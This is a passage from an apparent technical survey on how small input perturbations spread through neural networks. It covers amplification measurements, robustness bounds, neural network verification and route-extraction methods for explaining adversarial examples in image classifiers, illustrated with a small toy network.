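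In these models, normalisation acts only on the copy of the stream that enters each block. The residual connection carries the stream itself forward, so a change δ becomes δ + Jδ, where J now stands for the normalisation and the block together. The change therefore shrinks only if Jδ points far enough in the opposite direction to δ.

To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues added tiny random changes to the vector of one token. The changes grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, doubling the initial change doubled the resulting change, except when the changes were so small that rounding errors dominated. Jaca and colleagues interpret the plateau as the model mixing information from the context, and the final decline as the model settling on the next token. The measurements are consistent with this interpretation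 but do not test it.

Larger changes to real text produce more varied profiles. At each layer, Labiosa and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the average activations on the clean and the noisy text. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the distance was large at first and had fallen by 21% to 60% by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew, and it hardly shrank afterwards except when words were replaced by homophones. The distance also grew more in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the average distance in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the first third for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.1 times for the one with 14 billion.

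For Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the shape of the profile stayed nearly the same across three sets of tasks, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the task. But the late decline that Jaca and colleagues found may not hold for transformers in general, because their experiment used much smaller changes, a different measure and only two small models.

### Growth is not the same as harm

Later layers may discard a large internal change. If the toy network's input moves from (1, 0.5) by (0.197, −0.022), which lies in the null space found earlier, the score stays the same, but the hidden layer changes by 0.316, as much as when x2 rises by 0.1. Scale can also mislead. Multiplying both output weights and the threshold for "cow" by ten makes every amplification factor at the output ten times larger but doesn't change any answers.

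Real models show the same separation. Labiosa and colleagues tested three kinds of typing error that they had held back from their main analysis. These errors produced a difference at the last layer about five times larger in Llama-3-8B than in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved when the text had no typing errors, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60% to 72% of its own.

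Harm can also be measured in more than one way. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, corrupted Wikipedia text for GPT-2 in six ways. Altering 30% of the characters changed the generated text more than replacing 30% of the tokens did (0.88 against 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1), but gave a lower prediction loss (7.2 against 8.6). Altering characters also left the internal activations least similar to the originals, but this comparison is unreliable because altered characters can shift the tokens, as in the faulty pair above.

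Conversely, a small change can have a large effect later. When Jaca and colleagues made a tiny change to their model's prompt and let it generate text, about 90% of the paired runs produced identical tokens at first, and the internal difference sometimes shrank. Once a token differed, the runs separated quickly because every later token depended on it. This separation required attention to still reach the altered prompt. With attention windows of intermediate length, the prompt left the window before any token had changed, and the runs never separated.

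*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* (2024) reports that attacks on a ResNet-152 image classifier changed the final answer while the early and intermediate layers still largely represented the original class. An analyst looking for a large disturbance in the early layers might miss such an attack. In networks trained to resist attacks, however, *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that every layer contributed to the resistance and that earlier layers contributed more.

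Amplification helps predict failures when combined with a measure of how close the network was to changing its answer. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions in six ways and tried to predict which rewordings would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They based each prediction on the model's margin for the correct answer on the original question, the size of the internal change entering a chosen group of layers, and the amplification of that change through those layers. They tested the predictions on questions and types of rewording they had not used for fitting. A randomly chosen failure received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 95.3% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 91.0% in Gemma 4 31B.

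Much of this came from the margin. On Qwen, an earlier version reached 86.9% with the margin alone and 90.7% with internal measurements added. The researchers also chose the group of layers after examining the same questions, so the higher figures may be somewhat too high. The fitted scores still ranked failures usefully on a second dataset.

Hu and colleagues also show exactly what an amplification factor leaves out. Between two layers of the residual stream, a change δ becomes (1 + q)δ plus a part at right angles to δ, whose size is ρ times that of δ. The amplification factor G then satisfies

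G² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

Changing the direction of the right-angled part, the part at right angles to the incoming change, can change the network's output without changing G. In the toy network, a rise of 0.1 in x2 turns the change (0, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.3), so q = 2, ρ = 1 and G = 3.16. Flipping the right-angled part gives (−0.1, 0.3), which has the same G, but y rises by 0.3 instead of 0.9. In Qwen, swapping the direction of this part between examples could change the model's behaviour while q and ρ stayed fixed.

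### Changes that no later layer can undo

One way to address the objection is to measure only damage that later layers cannot repair. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, treat the first layers of a network as a fixed feature extractor. They take two inputs from different classes and look for small changes to both that make the extractor's outputs identical. After such a collision, the later layers receive the same numbers for both inputs, so the network gives both the same answer and misclassifies at least one. The size of the smallest changes that produce a collision therefore limits how robust any classifier built on those layers can be.

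For a linear extractor, the collision distance between two inputs can be computed exactly. The extractor maps the part of their difference that lies in its null space to zero, so an attacker only has to remove the part orthogonal to the null space. If each input moves halfway, the collision distance is half the length of that orthogonal part.

In the toy network, the input (1, 0.5) scores 5.5 and counts as "cow", while (0.5, 0.5) scores exactly 5 and does not. The inputs are 0.5 apart, so each would have to move 0.25 for them to coincide. Each would still have to move 0.25 for their hidden-layer values to coincide, because near these inputs h1 and h2 together determine x1 and x2 exactly. For their outputs to coincide, each input only has to move 0.028, which brings both scores to 5.25.

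An injective layer, which never sends two different inputs to the same activations, counts as perfectly robust by this last measure, however badly the layer arranges the information. The measure attributes all fragility to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. In convolutional networks, the intermediate layers usually have far more dimensions than the image, so the measure provides no information about them.

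Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, therefore follow the layer with a random linear projection to fewer dimensions and measure collisions in its output. Inputs whose difference the layer represents only weakly should then collide more easily. With two hidden units, the result depends heavily on the projection. The sum h1 + h2 equals 4·x2 near the two inputs above, so they collide without moving. The difference h1 − h2 equals 2·x1 − 2·x2, so each input has to move 0.18 before they collide. Even in a large network, a random projection differs from what the later layers compute, so the result measures how well the layer could support a robust classifier but does not locate the cause of a particular error.

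### Fragility from using too few directions

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a different reply in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, focusing on how many input directions the decision uses rather than how much a change grows. They argue that a classifier often relies on a small part of the evidence that separates two classes, so an attacker only has to alter that part.

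Their simplest theorem concerns a linear network and d random points in d dimensions, with each coordinate drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each point has its own label, and the network gives 1 at the correct output for each point and 0 at all the others. With high probability, any two points are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point can withstand any change up to about half that distance, which is about 39 for d = 3,072. But the network fails under some change no larger than a constant that does not depend on d. For d = 3,072, a change of a few units can flip its answer.

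The reason is that the output for one label must be zero on the other d − 1 points, so it can respond only along the one direction perpendicular to all of them. That label's own point has length about √d, but its component in this direction is a single standard normal number, typically around 1. An attacker can remove this component and create the corresponding one for another label with a total change whose size does not grow with d.

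According to Gao and colleagues, the best classifier tolerates random changes of order d and worst-case changes of order √d, while the network tolerates random changes of order √d and worst-case changes of order 1. The gap between random and worst-case changes, though striking in experiments, is therefore a factor of order √d for both. The network differs from the best classifier in that it tolerates only smaller changes of either kind, again by a factor of order √d.

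In nonlinear networks, the same idea applies to the angle θ between the gradient and the direction from one class to the other. An attack along the gradient has to move only about |cos θ| times as far as a direct move between the classes. In the toy network, reaching the threshold takes a move of 0.5 by lowering cow-likeness alone, but only 0.055 by moving against the gradient. The ratio is 0.11, the cosine of the angle between the gradient (1, 9) and the x1 axis. Multiplying the output weights by ten would leave this ratio unchanged, so it avoids the scale problem that amplification factors have.

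In *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on ten linear networks with 12 inputs. In nine, the measured ratio was within 0.05 of the predicted one. The tenth did not meet a condition of the theory, and its ratio was 0.78 instead of the predicted 0.07. They report similar results for networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet. The exact theorems assume random data, for which choosing the nearest point is a good rule. That rule works poorly on photographs, so the theorems do not show how much robustness a better classifier could gain there, or establish that feature compression is the "root cause" of fragility.

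Gao and colleagues argue that a fragile direction may be one part of a robust feature that the network uses incompletely. If so, deleting the direction would discard good evidence, and a better repair would be to make the network use the rest of the feature as well.

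## Bounding the growth for every small change

An amplification profile covers only the input pairs that an analyst tried, while the Jacobian covers every direction but only for changes too small to switch any unit on or off. Neither can rule out a harmful change that nobody tried, and the tests with 2,000 random perturbations per image showed how easy such a change is to miss. Ruling it out requires a bound that holds for every input within a stated radius, which programs called verifiers compute.

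A bound may be wider than the true range of outputs but never narrower. If the whole bound lies on the "cow" side of the threshold, no input within the radius can flip the answer. If the bound crosses the threshold, either the answer can flip or the bound is too wide.

### Multiplying the layer norms

A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by any amount moves the output by at most L times that amount. For a layer with weights W, the smallest such constant is the largest singular value, written ‖W‖. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1. For a change δ to the toy network's input, this gives

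|change in h| ≤ ‖W₁‖ · |δ| = 3.236 · |δ|

|change in y| ≤ ‖W₂‖ · |change in h| ≤ 3.606 × 3.236 · |δ| = 11.67 · |δ|

At (1, 0.5), the score is 0.5 above the threshold, so no change shorter than 0.5/11.67 = 0.043 can flip the answer. The true distance to the threshold is 0.055, because the gradient norm there is 9.06, the largest anywhere in this network.

The product is too large partly because the two layers' directions of greatest stretching don't line up, and partly because it counts the full change through every ReLU unit, even units that are off. This excess multiplies with depth. If every junction between layers in a 50-layer network contributed the same factor of 1.29 as here, the bound would be about 250,000 times too large.

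Harishankar (2026), in *Static Vulnerability Analysis of Neural Network Computational Graphs*, computed such products for three image classifiers. They were about 4 × 10^21 for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and 10^108 for EfficientNetV2-S. Even if the score cleared the threshold by 40, a constant of 4 × 10^21 would guarantee that it stayed above the threshold only for changes smaller than 10^−20. The products also ranked the networks poorly, since ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 had similar products but attacks succeeded on 24.1% of images for ResNet-50 and 71.3% for MobileNetV2. The ResNet-50 figure is surprisingly low, because Sutton and colleagues successfully attacked 94.2% of their images on the same architecture.

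Path-based norms remove part of the excess by multiplying only weights that lie on the same path. The absolute values of the four path products add up to 3 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 14, so if no input changes by more than r, y changes by at most 14r. The corresponding layer norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. It is 4 for the hidden layer and 5 for the output, so the product of norms gives a bound of 20r. The true maximum change in y is 10r.

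One forward run computes the path norm, using the absolute value of every weight and setting every input to 1. Rescaling weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged doesn't affect the path norm. For example, multiplying the weights into h1 by ten and dividing the weight out of it by ten raises the product of layer norms from 20 to 46, but the path norm stays at 14. The remaining excess comes from ignoring signs, so the two paths from x1, worth 3 and −2, count as 5 instead of 1.

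### Passing ranges through the network

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose each input lies within 0.1 of its value in (1, 0.5), so x1 is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h1 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and h2 between 0.1 and 0.9. Since the output weights are 3 and 2, y lies between 3 × 1.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 4.1 and 3 × 1.7 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.9.

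The true range of y is 4.5 to 6.5. The method gives a wider range because it doesn't account for the inputs that h1 and h2 share. For h1 to be 1.3, x1 has to be 0.9, but for h2 to be 0.1, x1 has to be 1.1. x1 can't have both values at once, so y never reaches 4.1.

This can cause false alarms. If each input may change by only 0.04, the lowest true score is 5.1 and the answer is safe, but interval propagation gives a lower bound of 4.94, which is below the threshold.

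Linear relaxation avoids much of this by keeping each unit's bounds as formulas in the inputs. Within 0.1 of (1, 0.5), both hidden units always stay on, so y is exactly 3(x1 + x2) + 2(−x1 + 3·x2) = x1 + 9·x2, and the bound is exact. Within 0.2, the sum z that enters h2 runs from −0.3 to 1.3, so the unit may be on or off and no single linear formula describes it. The method then encloses it between two straight lines:

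z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.8125 · (z + 0.3)

The upper line joins the values of ReLU at the two ends of the range. Substituting both lines into the formula for y gives the second row below.

| Each input within | Interval propagation | Linear relaxation | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 of (1, 0.5) | 4.1 to 6.9 | 4.5 to 6.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 |
| 0.2 of (1, 0.5) | 3.3 to 8.3 | 3.5 to 7.65 | 3.5 to 7.5 |

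The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, and a slope of 0 would have given 3.3 instead of 3.5. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, optimizes its linear bounds by gradient ascent. It also splits a problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off. Splitting on h2 gives the exact range of 3.5 to 7.5, but n uncertain units can require up to 2^n cases.

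Transformers add a further difficulty, because attention multiplies two quantities that both vary. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and at most k, but each bound is loose for some inputs. The smaller of the two is a tighter bound, but it isn't linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the smaller value as q − ReLU(q − k) so that they can reuse existing methods for ReLU. Their bounds were tighter than an earlier method's in most of 1,400 tests on ten models, including versions of the small language model TinyBERT.

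### Bounding the difference between two runs

These methods bound one run of the network at a time, but tracing a perturbation requires comparing two. Suppose two inputs both lie within 0.1 of (1, 0.5) and differ by at most 0.02 in each coordinate. Each score lies between 4.5 and 6.5, so subtracting one range from the other allows a difference of up to 2. Tracking the difference itself gives a tighter bound. The values of h1 differ by at most 0.04 and those of h2 by at most 0.08, so the scores differ by at most 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.28, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

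*ReluDiff* (2020) reports that leading verifiers struggled to prove even that two identical networks give the same output, so it tracks the difference between the networks. *DiffRNN* (2020) extends this idea to recurrent networks. It writes the difference between two activations as σ(x + δ) − σ(x), so that a bound on δ from the previous step limits this difference.

Both methods compare two networks on the same input. To compare two inputs to one network, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) duplicates the network and analyses the two copies together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) also tracks the difference between the copies. It describes the possible activations as a zonotope, the set of points reachable from a centre by moving limited distances along fixed directions.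 For inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, the two inputs share a movement of up to 0.45 either way, which cancels in the difference, and each has its own movement of up to 0.05.

Their method handled networks with 500 ReLU units, while the previous best had reached 15. It gives a guarantee for the whole input space, but only for pairs of inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Without this restriction the guarantee could never hold, because two inputs just on either side of a decision boundary always get different answers.

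*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) applies the same principle to up to 50 runs at once, which helps establish, for example, whether a single perturbation can fool the network on many images.

### Which widening is real

Bounds on the hidden units can show where a network may be fragile. One sign is a unit that could switch on or off within the radius. In the toy network, h2 can switch once each input may move by 0.125, while h1 can't switch until each may move by 0.75. Another sign is a range that widens quickly. When each input may move by 0.1 from the point (1, 0.5), the input ranges are 0.2 wide, the range of h1 is 0.4 wide and that of h2 is 0.8 wide. Both signs are stronger in h2, which carries most of a change in the background.

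A range can also widen because the method loses information. An analyst can check for this by searching for inputs that reach the ends of the range. Such inputs exist for h1 and for h2, so the network causes all the widening in the hidden layer. At the output, no input gives a score below 4.5 or above 6.5, so 2.0 of the interval's width of 2.8 comes from the network and 0.8 from the method. In a large network, the search may miss the true extremes and the bound may overshoot them, so the true width lies between the width the search finds and the width of the bound.

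Counting the units that could switch can also mislead. Let s = x1 + x2. For inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0.5), replacing h1 with 1.5 + ReLU(s − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − s) would keep every output the same but add two units that could switch. The program ReluSplitter rewrites networks in a similar way to produce harder problems for the verification contest. In the 2026 set, which also included original networks, two of the ten verifiers with listed results solved all 120 problems and four solved fewer than half.

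### How far verifiers reach

The contest grew from eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to thirteen programs and 30 sets in 2026. The largest network in the 2026 results described by Ladner and colleagues was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. The winner solved all 18 problems on it, although some allowed changes to only a single pixel.

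Harder tests show how much can be proved when every pixel may change. The networks below were specially trained to be easier to verify, and α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
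| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wide network in the second row has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it is not necessarily more fragile. Depending on the undecided images, its true accuracy under the worst allowed change is between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

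The contest's image transformers had only two or three layers, and the problems allowed pixel changes of up to 1/255. The overall winner solved 123 of 200 problems. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a false proof could easily go unnoticed because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had excluded images with known adversarial examples. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems. Eight of the thirteen programs, including the winner, gave at least one such answer, so a guarantee also depends on the verifier having no bugs.

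Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the effect of small changes to a language model's token embeddings. On 45 of 50 inputs, they certified that GPT-2 Small's predicted next token would still score higher than the other 19 leading candidates. They could certify this against the full vocabulary on only 20 inputs. The changes were at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so these results don't cover replacing even one word.

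The gap between what the method could certify and what a search for counterexamples suggested also widened with model size. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, the researchers tested whether heads in the second layer would keep attending most to the same token. They certified this in 41.1% of cases, while the search found no counterexample in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates part of its approximation error from samples and adds a safety factor, so its certificates there are not proofs, although the researchers found no counterexample to them in 450 tests.

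Guarantees over all prompts are even harder to obtain. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier with access only to a model's outputs may have to check every one. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. The paper also argues that training a model to have a small Lipschitz constant is not an easy solution, because it weakens the selective attention that transformers rely on and still certifies the model's behavior only for tiny changes.

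### When robust early layers protect the whole network

If a whole network is too hard to bound, one might try to limit only the change that its early layers pass on. The answer can't flip if the largest such change, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers, is smaller than the distance between the score and the threshold. At (1, 0.5), for example, the toy network keeps its answer as long as its hidden activations move by less than 0.5/3.606 = 0.139.

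Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, propose a different condition. They call the early layers F semirobust if some function G could still read the correct label from their activations under the worst allowed change, on average over the data:

E[ min over δ of y · G(F(x + δ)) ] ≥ γ

Here y is the label, taken as −1 or 1, and γ is the required level of agreement. Semirobust early layers are not enough by themselves, because the later layers may not use the information G could extract. The toy network's hidden layer preserves both inputs exactly near (1, 0.5), but the output responds nine times as strongly to grass as to shape.

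Craig and colleagues prove that the later layers are also semirobust if two further conditions hold. Each layer must share enough information with the one before it, and its agreement with the label must exceed the previous layer's by at least 1 under every allowed change. The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion. If G can return only −1 or 1, agreement can rise by at most 2 in total, so this condition can't hold across more than two later layers.

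Their experiments also show that robust early layers do not guarantee a robust network. They trained a ResNet-18 on attacked CIFAR-10 images until it classified 39.5% of attacked test images correctly. Putting ordinary weights back into the last four layers lowered accuracy on attacked images to 32.1%, and doing so in the last twelve lowered it to 16.6%. Retraining only those layers on attacked images restored the original accuracy after about eight passes through the data. Yet the ordinary later layers often shared as much information with their neighbours as the retrained ones did, so the measured dependence between layers did not explain the difference in robustness.

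## Extracting the routes inside an image classifier

Bounds show how much each unit's activation could change, but not which units a network relies on for a particular image. From 2018 onwards, several research groups developed ways to extract the route formed by these units from a trained image classifier. Most wanted to explain adversarial examples by comparing an attacked image's route with the original's.

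Researchers usually selected whole channels instead of single neurons when extracting routes. A channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces as it slides across an image, so all its neurons respond to the same pattern in different places.

Selecting the most active channels would be misleading, because a channel can respond strongly to something in the picture whether or not the classifier's answer depends on it. An early version of the datapath work by Cao and colleagues reports that, for a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, the most active channel in ResNet-101 responded to a ball, ahead of one that responded to a dog's head.

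### Learning a gate for every channel

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached a number called a gate to every channel and multiplied the channel's activations by it. A gate of 0 removes the channel and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. For each image x, they searched for the gates Λ that minimise

L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ · (sum of all gates)

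Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, f(x; Λ) is the same list with the gates in place, and L is the cross-entropy between them, which grows as the gated prediction moves away from the original. The second term penalises every open gate, so gates that hardly affect the prediction shrink towards zero. The method doesn't use the correct label, so it can also trace a wrong answer.

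The search starts with every gate at 1 and the network's weights frozen. It takes 30 steps of gradient descent, keeping each gate between 0 and 10. It then returns the gates with the lowest total from the steps at which the network's top prediction stayed the same. For VGG-16, the output is a list of about 4,000 gate values, and the channels with non-zero gates form the route.

On ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 kept its top answers with an average of 13.5% of its channels. Two simpler methods, which repeatedly removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations, had to keep about 89%. Gates above 1 may explain part of this difference because they let the remaining channels make up for the missing ones. Wang and colleagues also switched off the 1% of each route's channels with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 34%, so the routes include channels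 that the network needs.

The toy network has one score instead of class probabilities, so the squared difference in score can replace the cross-entropy. At (1, 0.5), the gated score is 4.5·g1 + g2, where g1 and g2 are the gates on h1 and h2. The smallest sum of gates that keeps the score near 5.5 comes from switching h2 off and amplifying h1 by a factor of 1.22.

### Finding the smallest set that keeps the prediction

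Cao and colleagues call their routes datapaths. They look for the set of channels S that minimises

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ · |S|

where p(x) is the original prediction, p(x; S) is the prediction with only the channels in S working, and |S| is their number. Trying every possible set would take far too long. The early version therefore handled each layer separately and estimated the effect of removing a channel as its activation times the gradient, which requires only one gradient calculation. The 2020 version optimises gates between 0 and 1 for all layers together and usually takes a few minutes.

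Capping the gates at 1 changes the result in the toy network because h1 can no longer make up for the loss of h2. Dropping h2 now lowers the score from 5.5 to 4.5, which adds 1 to the first term and removes λ from the second. Minimizing the total therefore keeps both hidden units in the datapath if λ, which the analyst chooses, is below 1, but only h1 if λ is between 1 and about 29.

An image can also have more than one datapath. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues found two almost equally good datapaths for one photograph of a deer, each using a different channel to detect the deer's head. If an extraction program picks one channel for the original image and the other for the attacked image, the routes appear to diverge even though nothing important has changed.

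To prevent this, the 2020 version extracts the routes one after another and penalises each for differing from the earlier ones. The penalty removes accidental differences, but because it applies to every difference, it could also hide real ones.

### Working backwards from the answer

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, avoided training gates altogether. Their method starts at the output unit for the predicted class and keeps the smallest set K of inputs to that unit for which

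(sum over K of activation × weight) ≥ θ · (value of the unit)

Ranking the products from largest to smallest gives this set directly. The method then repeats the step for every unit it has kept, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In a convolutional layer, it ranks only the inputs inside the patch that the filter covers. The result, called an effective path, marks each unit and connection as either included or not.

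With θ = 0.5, the calculation for the toy network at (1, 0.5) takes two steps.

| Unit | Value | Share to reach | Products | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 5.5 | 2.75 | 4.5 from h1, 1 from h2 | h1 |
| h1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 from x1, 0.5 from x2 | x1 |

The effective path is x1 → h1 → y. It explains the prediction reasonably well, since the cow's shape supplies most of h1 and h1 supplies most of the score. But it omits h2, which carries two thirds of the damage from a small change in the background. It also omits x2, so none of that damage travels along the path. Protecting only this path would leave the network just as sensitive to grass as before.

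The route doesn't change under attack either. When x2 falls to 0.44 and the answer flips, h1 still supplies 4.32 of the 4.96 at y, and x1 still supplies 1 of the 1.44 at h1, so the method returns x1 → h1 → y again. In a classifier with a separate output for each class, the trace would at least start from a different output unit after the flip.

Raising θ adds only some of the missing connections to the route. The connection from x2 to h1 enters once θ exceeds 0.67, and h2 and its connection from x2 enter once θ exceeds 0.82. The connection from x1 to h2 never enters because its product is negative and can't help reach a positive total. The method therefore can't show that the two paths through h2 nearly cancel.

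The same rule finds the fragile route if the analyst applies it to the changes between two runs instead of the values in one. When x2 rises by 0.1, y rises by 0.9, and h2 supplies 0.6 of that 0.9, which is more than half. All of the change in h2 comes from x2, so the route is x2 → h2 → y.

### How much of the network a route uses

Qiu and colleagues obtained the effective path of a class by merging the paths of all its correctly classified training images, keeping any connection that appeared in at least one. When they merged the paths for the whole training set at θ = 0.5, the result contained 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5 (a small digit classifier), 17.2% in VGG-16, 20.5% in AlexNet, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4.

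Different classes used partly different connections. For each pair of the ten digits in LeNet, Qiu and colleagues divided the number of connections that both classes used by the number that at least one of them used. The average was about 0.5, which means that two routes of equal size would share about two thirds of their connections. The digit 1 overlapped least with the rest, at about 0.35, while 5 and 8 overlapped by 0.6. Qiu and colleagues suggest that digits with similar shapes use similar routes.

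In ResNet-50, the merged route grew quickly over the first 50 ImageNet classes and more slowly after that. Later classes could therefore reuse many of the connections that earlier ones had added. This overlap complicates repair, because weakening a connection to correct one class may also affect others.

### Following the influence of an attack

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding adversarial robustness via critical attacking route*, looked for the neurons that amplify adversarial noise. They compared the noise's spread to that of a rumour in a social network. Their method uses gradients to pass influence from layer to layer, and builds an attacking route from the neurons that contribute most to the decision under attack. Images that stimulated these neurons more strongly were easier to attack. They also report that constraining these neurons made the network more robust.

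Gradients suit this purpose because they describe the effect of a change. In the toy network, the product of the weights along x2 → h2 → y is 6, twice the size of any other path's. The influence has to accumulate along the whole path, because a rule based only on the last connection would choose h1, whose output weight is 3, over h2, whose weight is 2.

The four methods differ in what they keep and how much computation they need. Qiu and colleagues measured the times for gates and effective paths.

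| Method | What it keeps | Computation for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Critical data routing paths | Channels whose learned gates stay open | 106 seconds on AlexNet, 406 on ResNet-50 |
| Datapaths | A small set of channels that preserves the prediction | A few minutes |
| Effective paths | The fewest inputs that supply a share θ of each unit | 1.4 seconds on AlexNet, 68 on ResNet-50 |
| Critical attacking route | Neurons with the most influence under attack | Gradients passed from layer to layer |

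### Where an attacked image changes route

Wang and colleagues compared the gates of an attacked photograph with those of the original and those of 50 ordinary photographs from the class that the attack produced. When an attack made the classifier label a tabby cat as a car wheel, the attacked image's gates resembled the original's in the early layers, diverged in the intermediate layers, and resembled those of car wheels in the higher layers. When the attack changed the label to tiger cat, the researchers could hardly see any divergence because the two classes already shared much of their route.

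Some of this pattern follows from the method. The gates have to preserve the predicted class, and the original and attacked images have different predictions. Their routes therefore have to separate somewhere before the output, and the useful information is where that separation starts.

Qiu and colleagues measured what share of an image's connections belonged to the merged route of its predicted class. The share was smaller for attacked images than for ordinary ones. In AlexNet, the gap was largest halfway through the network, where the convolutional layers meet the fully connected ones.

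When the trace started from the second most likely class, the result reversed, and attacked images fitted that class's route better than ordinary images did. The second most likely class for an attacked image is often its true class, so evidence for the right answer was still reaching the output. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on a ResNet-152 left the intermediate layers largely representing the original class. Both teams used such differences in routes to build detectors for attacked images.

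Cao and colleagues tested how often attacked images leave one route and join another in ResNet-101. At each layer, they measured how much closer the attacked image's route was to the target class's route than to the original's. They counted an image as switching routes only if this difference grew at every one of the last eight layers and was largest at the final one. When they used the target image with the most similar route, only 4.2% of misclassified images met this criterion, on average over 100 classes. With the gates of Wang and colleagues, 1.1% did.

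If a coin toss decided whether each rise occurred, eight in a row would occur about 0.4% of the time, so the pattern is probably real for some images. But the test is very strict, because a single layer that goes the other way disqualifies a case. Cao and colleagues also chose the better extraction method by how often it produced this pattern, so the higher figure is not independent evidence that the pattern is common.

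To examine individual images more closely, an expert would select the neurons that had changed and repeat the search, this time for a smallest set of earlier channels that preserved those neurons' activations instead of the final prediction. Limiting the search to the affected area was important because strong but irrelevant features elsewhere in the image otherwise dominated the results.

In the panda photograph, the trace led from the missing ear back to a channel that detects boundaries between black and white. The false monkey face started from a patch in the corner that the network had mistaken for an eye. In another example, the attack made the network classify a photograph of a cannon as a racket. It weakened the detection of the wheel's shafts and then of the wheel itself, and strengthened the response to streaks on the ground, which resemble a racket's net, and to the gun mount,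 which resembles a racket's throat.

These accounts are plausible, but the expert inferred them from heatmaps and contribution scores. A stronger test would have been to restore the boundary channel's activations and check whether the network predicted "panda" again.

Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, instead started from the pixels, sending each one separately through the filters of a VGG-16 and using the original run to decide which units were open. They then recorded, for each channel, the share of the image whose strongest pathways led there, which gave 5,696 numbers per image across 18 layers. When an attack made the network classify a deer as an aeroplane, the attacked image's pathways gradually shifted from those of the deer towards those of a real aeroplane.

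Yet the attacked images did not take on the profile of their new class. Lyu and colleagues compared 400 sets of an original image, an attacked version and a real image of the class the network now predicted. The attacked version's profile was further from the real image's than the original's was, even though the network gave the attacked version and the real image the same label. An attacked image may therefore reach the target class's output by an unusual route.

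Lyu and colleagues added 1 to every filter weight so that pathways would grow stronger with depth. But trained weights are usually much smaller than 1, so the resulting profiles may mostly reflect which units were open rather than how strongly the units were connected.

### Why keeping the answer is not enough

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) objected to choosing a route merely because it preserves the output. Removing some units changes the sums that enter the next layer, which can switch on units that were at zero in the original run. These units, which Khakzar and colleagues call dead, contributed nothing to the original answer, so a reduced network that uses them may give the same answer for a different reason.

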